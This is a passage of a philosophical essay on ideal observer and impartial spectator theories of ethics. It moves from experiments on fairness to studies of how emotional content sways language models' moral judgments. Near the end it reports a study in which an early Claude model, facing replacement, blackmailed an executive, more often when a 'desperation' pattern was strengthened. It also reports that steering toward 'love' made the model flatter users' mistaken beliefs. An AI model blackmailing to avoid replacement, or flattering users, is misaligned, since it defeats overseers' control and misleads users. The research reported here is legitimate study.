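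Konow (2012) adds in *Adam Smith and the Modern Science of Ethics*, a review of this kind of research, that spectators' decisions in an earlier report of the study varied significantly less than those of people with money at stake. Some of that difference is unsurprising, because people with a stake vary in how selfish they are as well as in what they think is fair, while spectators have no opportunity to be selfish.

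Konow also describes two questionnaire studies on the effect of information. In one, respondents judged eight imaginary disputes, and those who knew more about a dispute agreed more closely. In the other, which used six disputes, relevant information increased agreement and greatly reduced the bias of those who imagined having a stake, while irrelevant information did not increase agreement. This is encouraging for Firth because it suggests that people's judgments tend to converge as they learn more.

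The results still fall far short of showing that ideal observers would agree. Students at two universities judged a simple case in which nobody was ill, bereaved or in debt, and the experimenters had deliberately removed most reasons, other than a preference for equality, for dividing the money equally. A spectator who learned that the slower worker had a broken wrist might have thought differently about proportional pay, and spectators might have disagreed about how much the injury should count.

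The agreement among spectators in the experiment also doesn't show whether detachment made them fairer. They may have seen the just division more clearly because they were not involved. Or people who had met their partners may have noticed something that a stranger with a list of numbers would miss, such as how it feels to walk out with three times as much money as the person next to you.

An experiment with 192 participants at a German university comes closer to comparing a feeling judge with a dispassionate one. Aguiar, Becker and Miller (2010), in *Whose impartiality?*, gave three people unequal amounts of money that none of them had earned, and asked others to divide a further 180 units among them. For example, if the three began with 0, 20 and 100 units, a judge could leave them all with 100 by giving them 100, 80 and nothing. The experimenters gave some judges, called ideal observers,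 a fixed 40 units of their own. They gave others, called impartial spectators, a low, middling or high amount in the same arbitrary way as the people they were judging. They supposed that a judge who had shared somebody's luck might sympathize with him.

The observers left everyone with equal amounts in 68 per cent of their decisions, and the spectators in 54 per cent. When spectators departed from equality, they tended to favour whoever was in their own position. Spectators who had started with little gave the poorest recipient about 20 units more, on average, than observers did.

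Aguiar and colleagues didn't measure sympathy, so their result doesn't establish that sympathy makes judges partial and drives them apart. A spectator who had received almost nothing may have felt for the poorest recipient, or may have resented her own bad luck and compensated someone like herself. In either case, she had the kind of connection with one of the parties that Smith wanted his spectator to lack. Konow mentions another experiment, by Chavanne, McCabe and Paganelli, in which sharing an experience with one of the recipients had no effect on how the judge divided the money. Together, these studies give us a reason to keep the judge at an equal distance from everyone, but no clear reason to require that she feel nothing.

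### Predicting an omniscient judge

Even if all ideal judges agreed about the eviction, the landlord would have to find out what they thought before their verdict could guide her. In *On Why Hume's General Point of View Isn't Ideal—and Shouldn't Be* (1994), Sayre-McCord presents this difficulty as a consideration that shaped Hume's theory. An omniscient observer's reactions depend on subtle and distant effects that nobody else knows about. The tenant might meet his future wife in his next lodgings. The landlord might lose the building anyway and put twenty other people out of their homes. Her advisers would make different guesses about such effects, and so about how the observer would react.

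In *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, Kawall argues that we can predict how an ideal observer would respond without having its abilities, just as we can predict what a bat will do without having echolocation. He adds that our method need only be usually right, since we can't expect certainty in ethics any more than elsewhere.

Kawall also considers whether an omniscient observer might react to facts that would never occur to us. For example, the weather on a planet of Alpha Centauri might affect the observer's view of a white lie. Kawall compares this possibility to the worry that an evil demon is deceiving us about everything. We can't rule it out, but we have no reason to take it seriously without some explanation of why the observer would care about the weather there. Hidden motives and unforeseen consequences are different, because they often do matter. Kawall accepts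 that they sometimes put the right answer out of reach, but attributes this to our own limits rather than to a fault in the theory.

He then argues that Hume's alternative is no easier to apply. To judge someone from the general point of view, we need to know her real character, which she may be hiding, and who belongs to her narrow circle. Two people may also disagree about which of them has taken up that point of view. In a footnote he suggests that it may be more accessible than an ideal observer's only in the way that running at 100 kilometres an hour is more accessible to us than running at 150.

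I think this is a little unfair to Hume. His judge considers the usual effects of a trait and ignores accidents, so she doesn't need to know whether the tenant will meet a wife in his next lodgings. Advisers who would never agree about the results of this eviction might agree about what generally happens around a merciless landlord, because they would have fewer facts to argue about. But as Kawall says, some of the facts they ignored might be important.

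The comparison with the bat is also imperfect. A naturalist with a bad theory of bats soon sees a bat turn in a direction the theory didn't predict, but nobody ever sees an ideal observer react, so we can't check our predictions in the same way.

The nearest thing to a check is to watch how real people's judgments change as they learn more. If the landlord's neighbour changes his mind when he hears about the child, and others change theirs in the same direction, we have some idea of how a better-informed judge would differ from them. The questionnaire studies that Konow describes are a more careful version of this, but they show how human judges respond to information, and we have to assume that the ideal judge responds similarly. That assumption is modest if the judge feels roughly what people feel, but bold if he has no emotions, since we have never watched such a judge learn anything.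 The landlord might still predict an unemotional judge's reactions if she knew exactly what he wanted, as she can predict a chess program's move, but Firth's list doesn't specify what he wants.

### Why the verdict should move us

Even if the landlord finds out that an impartial spectator would disapprove of the eviction, she may still wonder why his disapproval should stop her. Nick Zangwill argued in 2003 that theories like these give the wrong answer. If being right consists in being something a certain judge would approve of, then someone who wants to do right wants to be the kind of person whose actions win approval. Yet people sometimes do something simply because it is right, without wanting anybody's approval.

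Ben-Moshe replies that people want to be *worthy* of approval, and he describes how a child might acquire this desire. A boy's mother mistakenly praises him for a drawing his brother made. He may enjoy the praise at first, but soon her mistake bothers him, and he wants praise only for what he did himself. Later he notices that his mother likes everything he draws, and he begins to want the opinion of somebody who knows about drawing and isn't fond of him. If he goes on in this way, he ends up wanting to deserve the approval of an informed and impartial spectator, and he can be satisfied even if nobody around him approves.

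The circularity that seemed to threaten Smith's account of this desire also threatens Ben-Moshe's. He answers that neither the desire nor the spectator comes first. The boy's idea of a good judge and his wish to satisfy one develop together, each correcting the other. While they are still developing, the boy may want to be worthy of approval for something that is wrong. Ben-Moshe doesn't think this matters here, because Zangwill asked why people pursue what they *believe* to be right.

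The reply explains a good deal about conscience, but it only partly answers Zangwill's objection. Harman's worry about the wrong motive still applies in part, since a landlord who spares the tenant in order to deserve approval is thinking partly of herself. Ben-Moshe could say that her wish to deserve approval stays in the background and guides her only when she is tempted not to spare the tenant. She would then usually act for the tenant's sake, and the spectator would explain why she sometimes has to remind herself to do so.

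Ben-Moshe also admits that he hasn't shown that most people have this desire. He says we might not know how to apply moral standards to someone who lacks it completely. This seems hasty, because a swindler who doesn't care what he deserves still wrongs the people he swindles, and we have no trouble saying so.

A feeling judge does better than an unfeeling one on this point. Ben-Moshe doubts that the approval of Firth's observer would satisfy a wish that began in ordinary social life, because that observer is hardly recognizable as human. The boy's case supports this doubt, since he wants a judge who doesn't love him but who has cared about a drawing. But he needs the judge to share some of his concerns, and an unemotional judge could do that too. If such a judge had a steady desire for people to keep their homes, it would also give the landlord reasons she could recognize as her own.

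### Why these idealizations and not others

In *Why Idealize?* (2005), Enoch demands a reason to idealize the judge. We have a good reason to read a watch in daylight with our glasses on, because we are then more likely to get the time right, and the time doesn't depend on our reading. Someone who thinks the ideal judge *tracks* moral facts can give the same kind of reason for wanting him informed and calm. But that reason isn't available to someone who thinks the judge's reactions *constitute* those facts, since there is no independent fact for him to get right. The idealization then looks like a device for avoiding embarrassing results.

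Enoch himself considers the answer that our practice of justifying moral claims already involves idealization. If we learn that a man who praises lifelong solitude has no idea what it is like, we stop trusting his opinion of it. Ben-Moshe develops this answer from Smith's account of how people come to imagine an impartial spectator. He argues that because people's approval already constitutes our initial assessment of what is proper, an improved judge's approval can constitute what really is proper.

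Most of this is convincing as a description of what people do, but the last step is weaker. Our starting from people's reactions and then correcting them doesn't show that the corrected reactions *make* things right. Looking at my watch again in better light gives me a more accurate reading, but my looking doesn't make it ten past four. A realist could accept everything Ben-Moshe says about how we correct our judgments and regard it as a good way of finding out what is right.

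Enoch rejects the appeal to our practices for a similar reason. He thinks moral argument aims at an objectivity that only realism can provide. Ben-Moshe answers that the practice requires that what is right not depend on what any actual person or group approves of, and that we be able to make sense of the idea that everyone is wrong, and perhaps always has been. A universal spectator allows for both, since he might condemn a custom that no society had ever questioned. Ben-Moshe's argument will appeal mainly to people who already doubt there are independent moral facts and want to keep as much objectivity as they can without them.

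For these people, appealing to our practices is also a way to check each trait separately. Our practices readily support requiring knowledge, disinterestedness and freedom from personal hatred, but they don't support banning every emotion. This favors a judge with feelings, although a theorist still needs a reason for saying that the judge *must* have them. Ben-Moshe includes sympathy on the grounds that we already connect certain features of human nature with morality, which a rationalist like Price would not accept.

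Ben-Moshe goes further and says that our practices don't support Firth's idealization, because his observer doesn't develop from our dealings with actual people. This is true of the observer's omniscience. But Firth also started from people's reasons for discounting one another's opinions, so the difference is one of degree. Enoch could similarly ask Smith's defenders why they stop idealizing where they do.

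### What justifies the standard itself

We can also ask whether we should use the impartial spectator as our standard at all. Sayre-McCord suggests examining whether we still accept our standards of judgment once we understand them. But this examination needs a standard too. If we ask the impartial spectator whether he approves of his own reactions, he is bound to say yes, because for Smith, approving of a feeling means noticing that it matches one's own, and the spectator's feelings match themselves. If we ask somebody else, we have to explain why that person should judge the spectator rather than replace him as the standard.

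In 2013 Sayre-McCord asked instead whether the spectator would approve of *our relying* on his reactions. Ben-Moshe thinks this question is just as trivial, since the spectator could have no reason to object. But he might well have one, so his approval would not be trivial. Smith called self-deceit the source of half the disorders of human life, and a well-informed spectator would know how often people imagine him taking their side. He might prefer them to follow a few plain rules about honesty and debt, as Hare's archangel recommends simple rules to people who can't think like an archangel.

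Ben-Moshe's own answer is that we, not the spectator, should judge the standard by its *accessibility*, meaning whether we can recognize the judge as the best version of our own moral selves. He thinks most people, including most slaveholders and Nazis, could reason from their wish to be worthy of approval to the conclusion that the universal spectator has authority over them, though they may choose not to. Nobody can recognize Firth's observer as the best version of his own moral self.

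One might demand a further standard to justify accessibility, then another to justify that one, and so on. Ben-Moshe replies partly by borrowing from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who argues that when a person identifies wholeheartedly with a desire, that commitment also settles any higher-level question he might ask about it. Ben-Moshe thinks the same is true of someone who identifies with his ideal moral self. He adds that creatures like us either could not understand a standard beyond this or could not be moved by it.

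Accessibility clearly favours a judge with feelings, but I worry that it favours a judge who resembles us, faults included. A planter asked to picture the best version of himself might picture a man of honour who is generous to his guests and firm with his slaves. Ben-Moshe would say that this is only the planter's societal spectator, and that the universal one would correct him. But then something other than accessibility must distinguish the two, because the planter recognizes the man of honour much more easily.

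Smith once shared this worry. In the first edition of his book, as Konow points out, he compared the spectator we imagine to a mirror, and remarked that nothing smooths wrinkles so well as a man's imagination when he looks at the faults of his own character. He later cut that passage but kept another, in which he says that the spectator within us often needs a real one to wake him, and that a stranger does this better than a friend. Konow concludes that to find out what is fair we should ask actual third parties, preferably many, since their individual errors will tend to cancel out. That would help with the planter's vanity, but not with a prejudice that all the third parties shared.

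Smith also attributes one human failing to the impartial spectator himself. Suppose two builders each carelessly drop a brick from the same scaffold. One brick lands in a flower bed and the other kills a man. Smith thought we resent the second builder much more, though he was no more careless, and that even the impartial spectator feels this to some extent. A judge without emotion could blame both builders equally. Someone who considers the difference unfair has a reason to want that judge for this case, even if she recognizes little of herself in him. But the dead man's family would probably find it strange if a judge felt the same about both accidents.

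## Whether an AI system could be a dispassionate observer

Software seems well suited to judging both builders equally blameworthy, because a program can assess how careless each of them was without feeling anything about the death. In 2017, before today's language models existed, Giubilini and Savulescu proposed an "artificial moral advisor", a program modelled on Firth's ideal observer that would give dispassionate moral advice.

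### What the advisor would do

The proposal starts from small cases in which people fall short of standards they already hold because they lack the time and information to apply them. For example, a woman wants to recycle her coffee cup but doesn't know what it is made of or where the contents of each bin end up, and a shopper who cares about hens chooses his eggs by the picture on the box.

The advisor would work much like a phone app that finds a cheap restaurant nearby. It would gather information, organize it by the user's criteria and report which option fits best, but some of the criteria would be moral, such as that the restaurant pays its staff properly. A user with no moral theory could answer questions about particular cases, and the program would work out her rules from the answers.

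The landlord might tell the program that people should keep their agreements and that the bereaved deserve some mercy, and how much each principle matters to her. The program could then look up the bank's terms and local rents, estimate how long the tenant would need to find somewhere else to live, and rank the landlord's options.

Giubilini and Savulescu suggest that a panel of moral experts should limit the user's freedom with some basic filters, so that the program never advises anyone to kill or steal. Within those filters, a Catholic could use a version that applies Catholic doctrine, and a utilitarian could use a different one. They admit that killing and stealing are occasionally right, but think such cases are rare enough for the program to leave them to the user.

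### Comparing the advisor with Firth's observer

The advisor is most like Firth's observer in its consistency, since it gives the same advice whenever it has the same criteria and information. It is also disinterested by default, favouring no particular person, but its user can tell it to favour someone, which nobody can do with Firth's observer.

Giubilini and Savulescu describe the advisor as dispassionate "exactly like Firth's ideal observer", and say that love and compassion would not affect it. This goes further than Firth, whose definition allows compassion, and makes the advisor dispassionate in the wide sense. It could still recommend emotions to its user, such as compassion for someone in pain or anger at a serious injustice. They think we need a dispassionate standpoint to tell reliably which emotions are appropriate in a situation.

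No program can collect every fact, so the advisor cannot be omniscient or picture everything at once. Unlike Firth's observer, it therefore needs a criterion of relevance, which it takes from the user. If the landlord's criteria cover only arrears and the law, nothing directs the program to find out that the tenant's child has died, which Firth's observer would know and could respond to.

The filters also depart from Firth's account, because his observer starts with no ethical facts, while the advisor starts with a ban on advising people to kill. The ban is sensible in a practical tool, but it means that nobody could use the tool's verdicts to explain why killing is wrong.

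The advisor is also not absolutist. Its advice always has the form "if these are your principles, you ought to do this", so two landlords with different principles could receive opposite advice about identical tenants. Giubilini and Savulescu reject relativism as a theory of ethics, but they think a relativistic advisor respects its users' autonomy and is a practical first step.

But their relativism is looser than Brandt's, because the advisor works from the principles a user holds now, not from how she would react if she had the ideal traits. Suppose a landlord believes that tenants who are behind on rent deserve no consideration, but would give up this belief if she vividly imagined an evening in such a tenant's life. The advisor would still apply her belief, whereas Brandt's version would discount it.

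Finally, the advisor isn't normal in other respects, because it isn't a person. Giubilini and Savulescu answer that the user is a normal person, so the user and the program together are normal in every respect she hasn't handed over to it. This changes Firth's account more than it may seem. His observer cared about the eighty families in the valley only because he was a normal human being, whereas a person who uses the advisor has to do all the caring herself.

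### Whether software can do the work of emotions

Giubilini and Savulescu name two jobs that emotions do in moral judgment and that software could do better.

Emotions serve partly as a shortcut in moral judgment. No person can work out all the likely effects of every option, so a flash of fear or disgust stands in for the calculation. This is fast and often good enough, but it introduces biases. A program could do the calculation and supply "the real thing" instead of a rough substitute.

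Emotions also direct attention. Disgust may make a passer-by notice that a man is drinking heavily in the street before she has thought about whether it matters. But people also feel disgust at things that harm nobody, and research has found that those who are easily disgusted are more likely to condemn homosexuality. A program could point out whatever matters by the user's own standards, without the false alarms that disgust produces.

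The argument about shortcuts works well when an emotion estimates something we can measure another way. A nervous passenger's fear is a poor estimate of the risk of a plane crash, and accident statistics are a better one. Pity is only partly like this. If the landlord's pity is a guess about how much the tenant will suffer, software may estimate it more accurately. But her pity also gives his suffering a certain weight against the unpaid rent, and it isn't obvious what quantity that weight estimates. A program can weigh the suffering against the rent only after somebody has specified how much each counts.

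The argument about attention has a similar gap. Emotions draw our attention to things our standards cover, and sometimes to things they leave out. Suppose the landlord's rule is to treat all her tenants alike. She passes the tenant's door, sees a pair of child's boots still on the mat, and feels uneasy. Her unease may lead her to see that the rule leaves something out. A program that looked only for what was relevant under her rule would ignore the boots.

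Giubilini and Savulescu have a partial answer. They imagine the advisor proposing values that the user hadn't considered and using stories or games to encourage empathy, which might well help her. But a story that makes her feel for the tenant relies on her emotions, so it doesn't show that software can replace them.

They also acknowledge that emotions move people to act. Some patients with brain damage know how they should behave but don't do it, because emotions such as sympathy and guilt no longer work properly. The advisor can't supply the missing motive, but it could use sensors to warn a user whose bodily state might distort her decision. One study found more aggression between spouses when their blood sugar was low, so a warning might persuade a couple to eat before they argue. Such a warning might also have helped the landlord when her brother was in the room.

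### The approval that software cannot supply

On a view like Hume's, judging that an act is right requires a feeling of approval, and Giubilini and Savulescu concede that the advisor can't supply it. They present this as a point about the user, who would need emotions to endorse the advice.

The concession also affects what the advice rests on. The advisor avoids the reaction argument, which applies to judges with neither emotion nor concern, by giving only conditional verdicts, since it can work out which option best fits a list of principles without approving of anything. But the landlord wanted to know whether to evict her tenant, and a conditional verdict answers that only if somebody vouches for the principles. If Hume is right, the principles rest on her own approval, and she is in debt, has an angry brother and can't fully imagine the tenant's evenings. Firth idealized his judge so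 that rightness would not depend on reactions like hers. The advisor improves her information and calculations but leaves her reactions as they were. The filters have the same problem, because they rest on what a panel of experts approves of.

Giubilini and Savulescu could reply that the user's approval would change as she used the program. When its advice surprised her, she would have to revise her principles or her judgments about particular cases, and so might move towards reflective equilibrium, in which the two fit together. They imagine someone who wants to help others as effectively as possible and learns that this means giving away half her income. She might settle on giving a third, or decide that utilitarianism demands too much.

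She would then understand her principles better than before. But the program couldn't determine whether she should change the principle or reject the advice. She would have to decide by how each struck her, which on Hume's view is again a matter of feeling. A rationalist such as Price would say that she can see by reason which principles are true. If so, the advisor would need that power of reason to give her more than conditional advice, and Giubilini and Savulescu don't claim that it would have it.

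### Users whose values change

A different objection is that people have no stable set of values to enter into an AI advisor. Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Moral Advisors*, draw on research suggesting that the brain uses two systems to evaluate actions. One attaches learned values directly to kinds of action, and the other predicts an action's consequences. Their relative influence varies with a person's goals, her experience, the time available and the difficulty of the task, so she may judge two cases with the same structure differently. Her values can also change suddenly, for example when she watches the video of George Floyd's murder. Liu and colleagues conclude that there is never a moment when a person is free of bias and can enter her "true" values.

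Suppose the landlord sets up the advisor on the evening after her brother's shouting match with the tenant and, in a bad temper, gives mercy very little weight. The program has no temper, but it applies her criteria consistently for the next year, so her anger that evening continues to affect its advice.

Liu and colleagues also argue that this variability is often valuable, because people have to adapt to new situations. They think it fits moral particularism, the view that a feature which counts in favour of one act may count for nothing in another. Their evidence that judgments vary is stronger than their evidence that the variation is valuable. A landlord might be more merciful because a tenant is bereaved or because she herself has just had a good lunch, and only the first reason reflects a difference between her tenants. Research on how judgments vary can't by itself establish which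 variations are worth keeping. But the advisor's designers would face that question too, since they would have to decide which of a user's conflicting judgments the program should follow.

The filters raise a smaller version of the problem. Liu and colleagues point out that a ban on racial discrimination could conflict with a user's wish to support minority-owned businesses, and a ban on all violence would rule out tackling an armed attacker. Giubilini and Savulescu expect such exceptions to be rare, but Liu and colleagues reply that people's values conflict every day. They also doubt that surprising advice will prompt users to reflect. Some may accept it without thinking, and others may ignore it or look for a second opinion.

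### Having no feelings and being unmoved by emotion

Language models, the programs behind current chatbots, don't need anyone to enter a list of principles. Their developers train them on enormous amounts of human writing, and most will give an opinion about the eviction if somebody describes it. If we suppose, for the sake of argument, that they feel nothing, they may seem dispassionate.

An AI system without feelings can still be influenced by emotional content. For example, a program that marks school essays might learn to give extra marks for the word "heartbreaking". Conversely, a magistrate can loathe a defendant and still give him a fair sentence.

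Read literally, Firth's definition counts the marking program as dispassionate but not the magistrate. Firth's purpose suggests the opposite, since we discount the brother's opinion because of how his rage affects it. Taking away a person's emotion also takes away its influence on their judgment, but a program could learn from angry people's writing to judge as they do without ever being angry. We should discount that program's opinion for the same reason.

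However, Firth's purpose doesn't require a judge who is unmoved by emotion. The tenant's grief is a non-moral fact, and a judge whose verdict would be the same whether or not he was grieving might be overlooking something important. She should be able to change her mind when she learns how people feel, but not because she dislikes one of them or hears the same facts in a more moving tone of voice.

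### Adding the narrator's emotion

Researchers can test whether emotional content affects a language model's judgments without settling whether the model feels anything. In April 2026, Saim and Jiang reported an experiment on seven models in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* They took 4,678 situations from an internet forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, choosing ones on which opinion was divided. In one, the narrator was buying a pedigree puppy instead of adopting a shelter dog. They then used the language model GPT-5.1 to write two more versions of each situation, one with a positive emotion and one with a negative one, so that the narrator bought the puppy "feeling joy" or "feeling remorse". The seven models rated how acceptable each version was, from 1 to 7.

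Saim and Jiang repeated the test with 1,008 claims about what somebody deserves, in groups of two reasonable and two unreasonable claims. For example, a woman is justified in expecting her boyfriend to take her to dinner because it is their anniversary, but not because she has cheated on him. They checked how often an added emotion reversed a model's ranking of the reasonable and unreasonable claims. In the table, the changes in rating come from the forum situations and the reversals come from these claims.

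| Model | Average change with positive emotion | Average change with negative emotion | Rankings reversed (positive / negative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | +1.21 | −1.15 | 18% / 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.92 | −0.52 | 11% / 20% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.79 | +0.12 | 14% / 16% |
| Qwen-3-30B | +0.64 | +0.15 | 3% / 4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.47 | −0.45 | 7% / 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 | 4% / 3% |
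| Gemini-3-Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 | 3% / 4% |

The number before "B" in a model's name is roughly its size in billions of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets. On average, the ratings of the two smallest models changed most, and those of GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Flash changed least. GPT-5.1's average change was near zero, but its changes had a standard deviation of about 0.8, so its rating of a particular situation could easily move up or down by most of a point. Remorse tended to raise an act's acceptability rating, and relief often lowered it.

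Four people also rated 100 of the situations. Their ratings rose on average by 0.20 with a positive emotion and by 0.25 with a negative one. Saim and Jiang conclude that people don't share the models' systematic tendency, but four raters are too few to establish this, especially as they differed widely. Negative emotions lowered one person's average by 0.26 and raised another's by 0.85. The average shifts of GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Flash were also no larger than the human raters'.

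The models may not have been wrong to change their judgments. Some of the rewritten situations began "Out of anger" or "Out of compassion", which reveals the narrator's motive. Smith's spectator would want to know this, and Firth's observer would already know it. Even remorse may be a reason to think a little better of someone. The claims about what someone deserves are better evidence of a fault, because an anniversary justifies expecting dinner whether the woman is angry or cheerful. But the formula for a reversal also counts cases in which the emotion corrected a ranking that the model originally got wrong, so the percentages may overstate the harm.

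The instructions may also have enlarged the effect. They presented all three versions together and told each model to consider how much the added emotion changed the act's acceptability, which suggests that it changed something. The emotion also always belonged to the person in the story, whereas in the reservoir case the judge herself was irritated. To recreate her situation, an experimenter could insult a model for several minutes and then ask it about a stranger's eviction.

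### Adding the victims' suffering

In March 2026, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) put the emotion in the dilemmas themselves. For *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, they gave 22 models 302 dilemmas in which a person must either keep or break a moral rule. In one, the only way to save hostages from a gang is to kill the gang's leader. Where a dilemma allowed it, they wrote up to three variations. One spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, such as preventing further crimes. Another described the suffering that breaking it would relieve, for example by mentioning a recording of the hostages' terrified screams. The third made the hostages "your family".

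Each model answered every version 60 times, in three wordings and with the two options in either order. Each session included only one version. Sauter and Schirmer found that nearly all the models chose to break the rule more often, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. Spelling out the benefits had the largest average effect, followed by describing the suffering.

In this study, among models whose size is public, descriptions of suffering raised the rate of rule-breaking by 4.6 points in those with fewer than 10 billion parameters and by 9.2 points in the larger ones. Only four models were in the larger group, so the difference may not be reliable. It also need not conflict with Saim and Jiang's findings. A larger model could be both better at ignoring a narrator's mood and more responsive to a victim's distress, which would be a good combination in a judge. The two studies differ in too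 many other ways to test this explanation.

Sauter and Schirmer also put 20 of the dilemmas to 132 people, mostly young Europeans, and asked them to follow their first intuition. Describing the suffering shifted their answers by 10.5 points, making the victims relatives shifted them by 12.2, and spelling out the benefits shifted them by 8.3. Most of the models, by contrast, responded most strongly to the benefits.

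For Firth, it matters why a description of screaming changes a verdict. The screams don't alter what will happen if the leader lives or dies, and a judge who had vividly pictured the kidnapping from the start would already have imagined terrified people. If the recording changes a model's answer, the model most likely gave their terror too little weight before. That is a failure of omnipercipience, like that of the judge who knew the reservoir file only as a list of facts, and making the model less emotional would not fix it.

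The models failed in different ways. In a dilemma about banning a controversial user from a social media platform, some GPT and Claude models completely reversed their choice after reading about sleepless nights and anxiety. In dilemmas about assisted dying, descriptions of agony moved the human participants but hardly affected most models. Sauter and Schirmer suspect that safety training had fixed the models' answers in advance.

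The family variation only loosely tests whether a model is disinterested. Someone can believe that *anyone* may go further to save their own family, and this belief passes Firth's test because it can be stated without names. A better test would ask a model to judge a stranger's act, then judge it again with only the names changed.

Consistency is easier to assess. Sauter and Schirmer averaged over different wordings and both orders of the options because earlier researchers had found that such changes alone can alter a model's moral answers. The order of the options gives no information about the hostages, so a judge whose answer changes with it has a fault on any theory, whether or not emotion is involved.

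The newest models in the two studies were GPT-5.1, Gemini-3-Flash and two Claude 4.5 models, all from 2025, and their makers have since released others. It is hard to predict from past changes how those would do. In Sauter and Schirmer's results, newer Llama and DeepSeek models were more sensitive to context than their predecessors, while newer OpenAI and Anthropic models were less sensitive.

### Choosing how far a model is moved

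Developers can change how sensitive a model is to emotional detail. Sauter and Schirmer recorded the internal activity of one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, as it read plain and emotional versions of the same dilemmas. They averaged the differences in activity between the two versions, giving more weight to dilemmas in which the emotional version had changed the model's answer. The resulting pattern roughly corresponds to the effect of the emotional detail. They could then add this pattern to the model's activity, or subtract it, while the model considered new dilemmas.

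They did this at strengths from −5 to +5. In their analysis, descriptions of suffering made the unaltered model about 2.4 percentage points more willing to break the rule, and each step in strength raised or lowered that figure by about 2.6 points. At the negative end, vivid suffering made the model *less* willing to break a rule to relieve it. Scores on general tests of knowledge and reasoning fell by one to three points.

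Somebody therefore has to choose how sensitive the model should be. Sauter and Schirmer suggest that a legal system might need a model that follows rules strictly, while a personal assistant might need one that gives weight to feelings and relationships. They regard the right level as an open moral question, and warn against simply copying humans, who favour their own relatives.

Firth's theory settles part of the question. The order of the options and hostility towards a particular person should have no effect. But Firth left how much the hostages' terror should count to the psychology of a normal human being, which a language model doesn't have. A developer couldn't find the answer by adjusting a model until vivid descriptions stopped affecting it, either. The recording wouldn't affect a judge who had cared about the hostages and fully imagined their terror from the beginning, but it also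 wouldn't affect a judge who didn't care about them at all.

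## Whether an AI system could be a sympathetic spectator

Smith's spectator would respond to the hostages' terror because he would feel some of it himself. An AI system might be such a spectator, so that its own sentiments settled what was right, or it might only report what he would feel. A system that reports is like a theatre critic's assistant, who may be able to predict the critic's next review from having read all the others, but is wrong if the review turns out differently. To be the spectator, a system would need sentiments of its own, as the critic has. To report, it would only need to be right about the spectator's sentiments, although no such spectator actually exists.

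### Imagining and feeling

Smith's spectator imagines himself in another person's situation, feels something as a result, compares his feeling with the other person's, and approves if they match. To do the imagining, an AI system has to work out from a description what the situation is like, even if the person in it doesn't say how he feels or doesn't realize what is happening to him.

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) give some evidence that a language model can do this. They asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write stories about characters with 171 different emotions, without naming the emotions. They found a characteristic pattern for each emotion by averaging the model's internal activity over the stories for that emotion. The pattern for desperation appeared when a user wrote that they had been out of work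 for 18 months, had no savings and had just received an eviction notice.

In another test, a user wrote that they felt great because Tylenol had taken away all their pain, and asked for help getting more. The pattern for terror was stronger when the user had taken 8,000 milligrams, a dangerous dose, than when they had taken 1,000. The response followed the user's situation rather than their mood, as it does in Smith's onlookers, who feel anguish for a man who has lost his reason even though he is laughing and singing.

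Smith thought we imagine other people's troubles using only what we have felt ourselves. A system that feels nothing would have to rely on what people have written about their feelings. It would not be imagining in Smith's sense, but it could still be right about the overdose.

It is harder to show that a system feels anything as a result. The emotion patterns do affect the model's behaviour. In one experiment, an early version of the model played an assistant at a fictional company that was about to replace it, and found out that the executive in charge was having an affair. It blackmailed him in 22 per cent of runs. Strengthening the pattern for desperation raised the rate to 72 per cent, and weakening it lowered the rate to zero. The researchers call such effects "functional emotions" and don't claim that the model experiences anything.

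Anthropic compares the model to an actor whose beliefs about a character's emotions affect his performance. The comparison shows the limits of the evidence, since an actor can play a desperate man without being desperate. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) points out that a model can represent fear as belonging to a user or a fictional character. To show that a system has emotions of its own, researchers would have to find states that depend on its history and circumstances, and that the emotion concepts in its training text don't fully explain.

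Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, argue that the patterns are better described as representations of emotion concepts. When a person is afraid, their attention narrows, their decisions speed up, and these changes last for a while. Goldenberg and Gross see no evidence of similar changes in Claude, but they would be willing to say that a system with such changes had emotions, even if it had no body and no conscious feelings.

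Smith's spectator would not need lasting emotions, because he imagines himself in the sufferer's place only for a moment. It therefore matters less that the patterns in Claude seem to follow the passage it is processing and don't persist through a conversation. But the spectator does need conscious feeling, since the grief he shares with a widow is supposed to hurt, so a system without conscious feeling could pass Goldenberg and Gross's test and still not sympathize in Smith's sense.

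### Comparing and approving

The spectator has to distinguish his own feeling from someone else's to compare them. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the model represents the current speaker's emotions and the other person's with nearly unrelated sets of patterns. Its replies also don't simply echo the user's mood. For eight messages that called for a reply in a different tone, the emotion patterns at the end of the message correlated only weakly with those just before the reply.

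However, the model uses the same two sets of patterns for any two speakers, including invented ones, and the researchers found none that it uses only for itself. If a model represents the tenant's anger as 9 out of 10 and a bystander's as 4, it can calculate the difference without feeling anything. But it is comparing two other people, whereas Smith's spectator compares the tenant's anger with his own.

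In these experiments, the model's preferences come closest to approval. The researchers had it choose between pairs of activities from a set of 64, then used its choices to rate each activity much as chess players are rated from their games. Strengthening the pattern for bliss while the model processed an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and strengthening the pattern for hostility lowered it by 303. The pattern for anger was active while the model considered, and then refused, a request to keep young, low-income users hooked on a game with chance-based features. This resembles the resentment that Smith's spectator feels on behalf of people who don't know that someone is wronging them.

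Other results show why warmth isn't enough for approval. Smith's spectator can feel sorry for someone without going along with him, but when the researchers strengthened the model's pattern for love, it generally became more likely to go along with users' mistaken beliefs. When they weakened the pattern, the model became harsher. For example, when a user wrote that their paintings predicted disasters, the model normally asked how many of the paintings had *not* come true, but with the pattern strengthened, it called the paintings a gift.

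If approval is a feeling, as Smith thought, a system that feels nothing cannot approve of anything. On a theory that requires only calm desires, the model's preferences might be enough. But even if a future system had feelings, they would not automatically settle what is right. Sofroniew and colleagues found that further training, after Sonnet 4.5 had learned to predict text, strengthened its patterns for gloomy and reflective emotions and weakened those for exuberant and spiteful ones. If the model's sentiments made acts right or wrong, its developers could change what is right by training it differently.

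People who accept the impartial spectator's authority do so because he lacks the faults they find in actual bystanders. A machine with feelings would be another actual bystander, so we would have to check it for such faults too.

### Three ways to report a spectator's feelings
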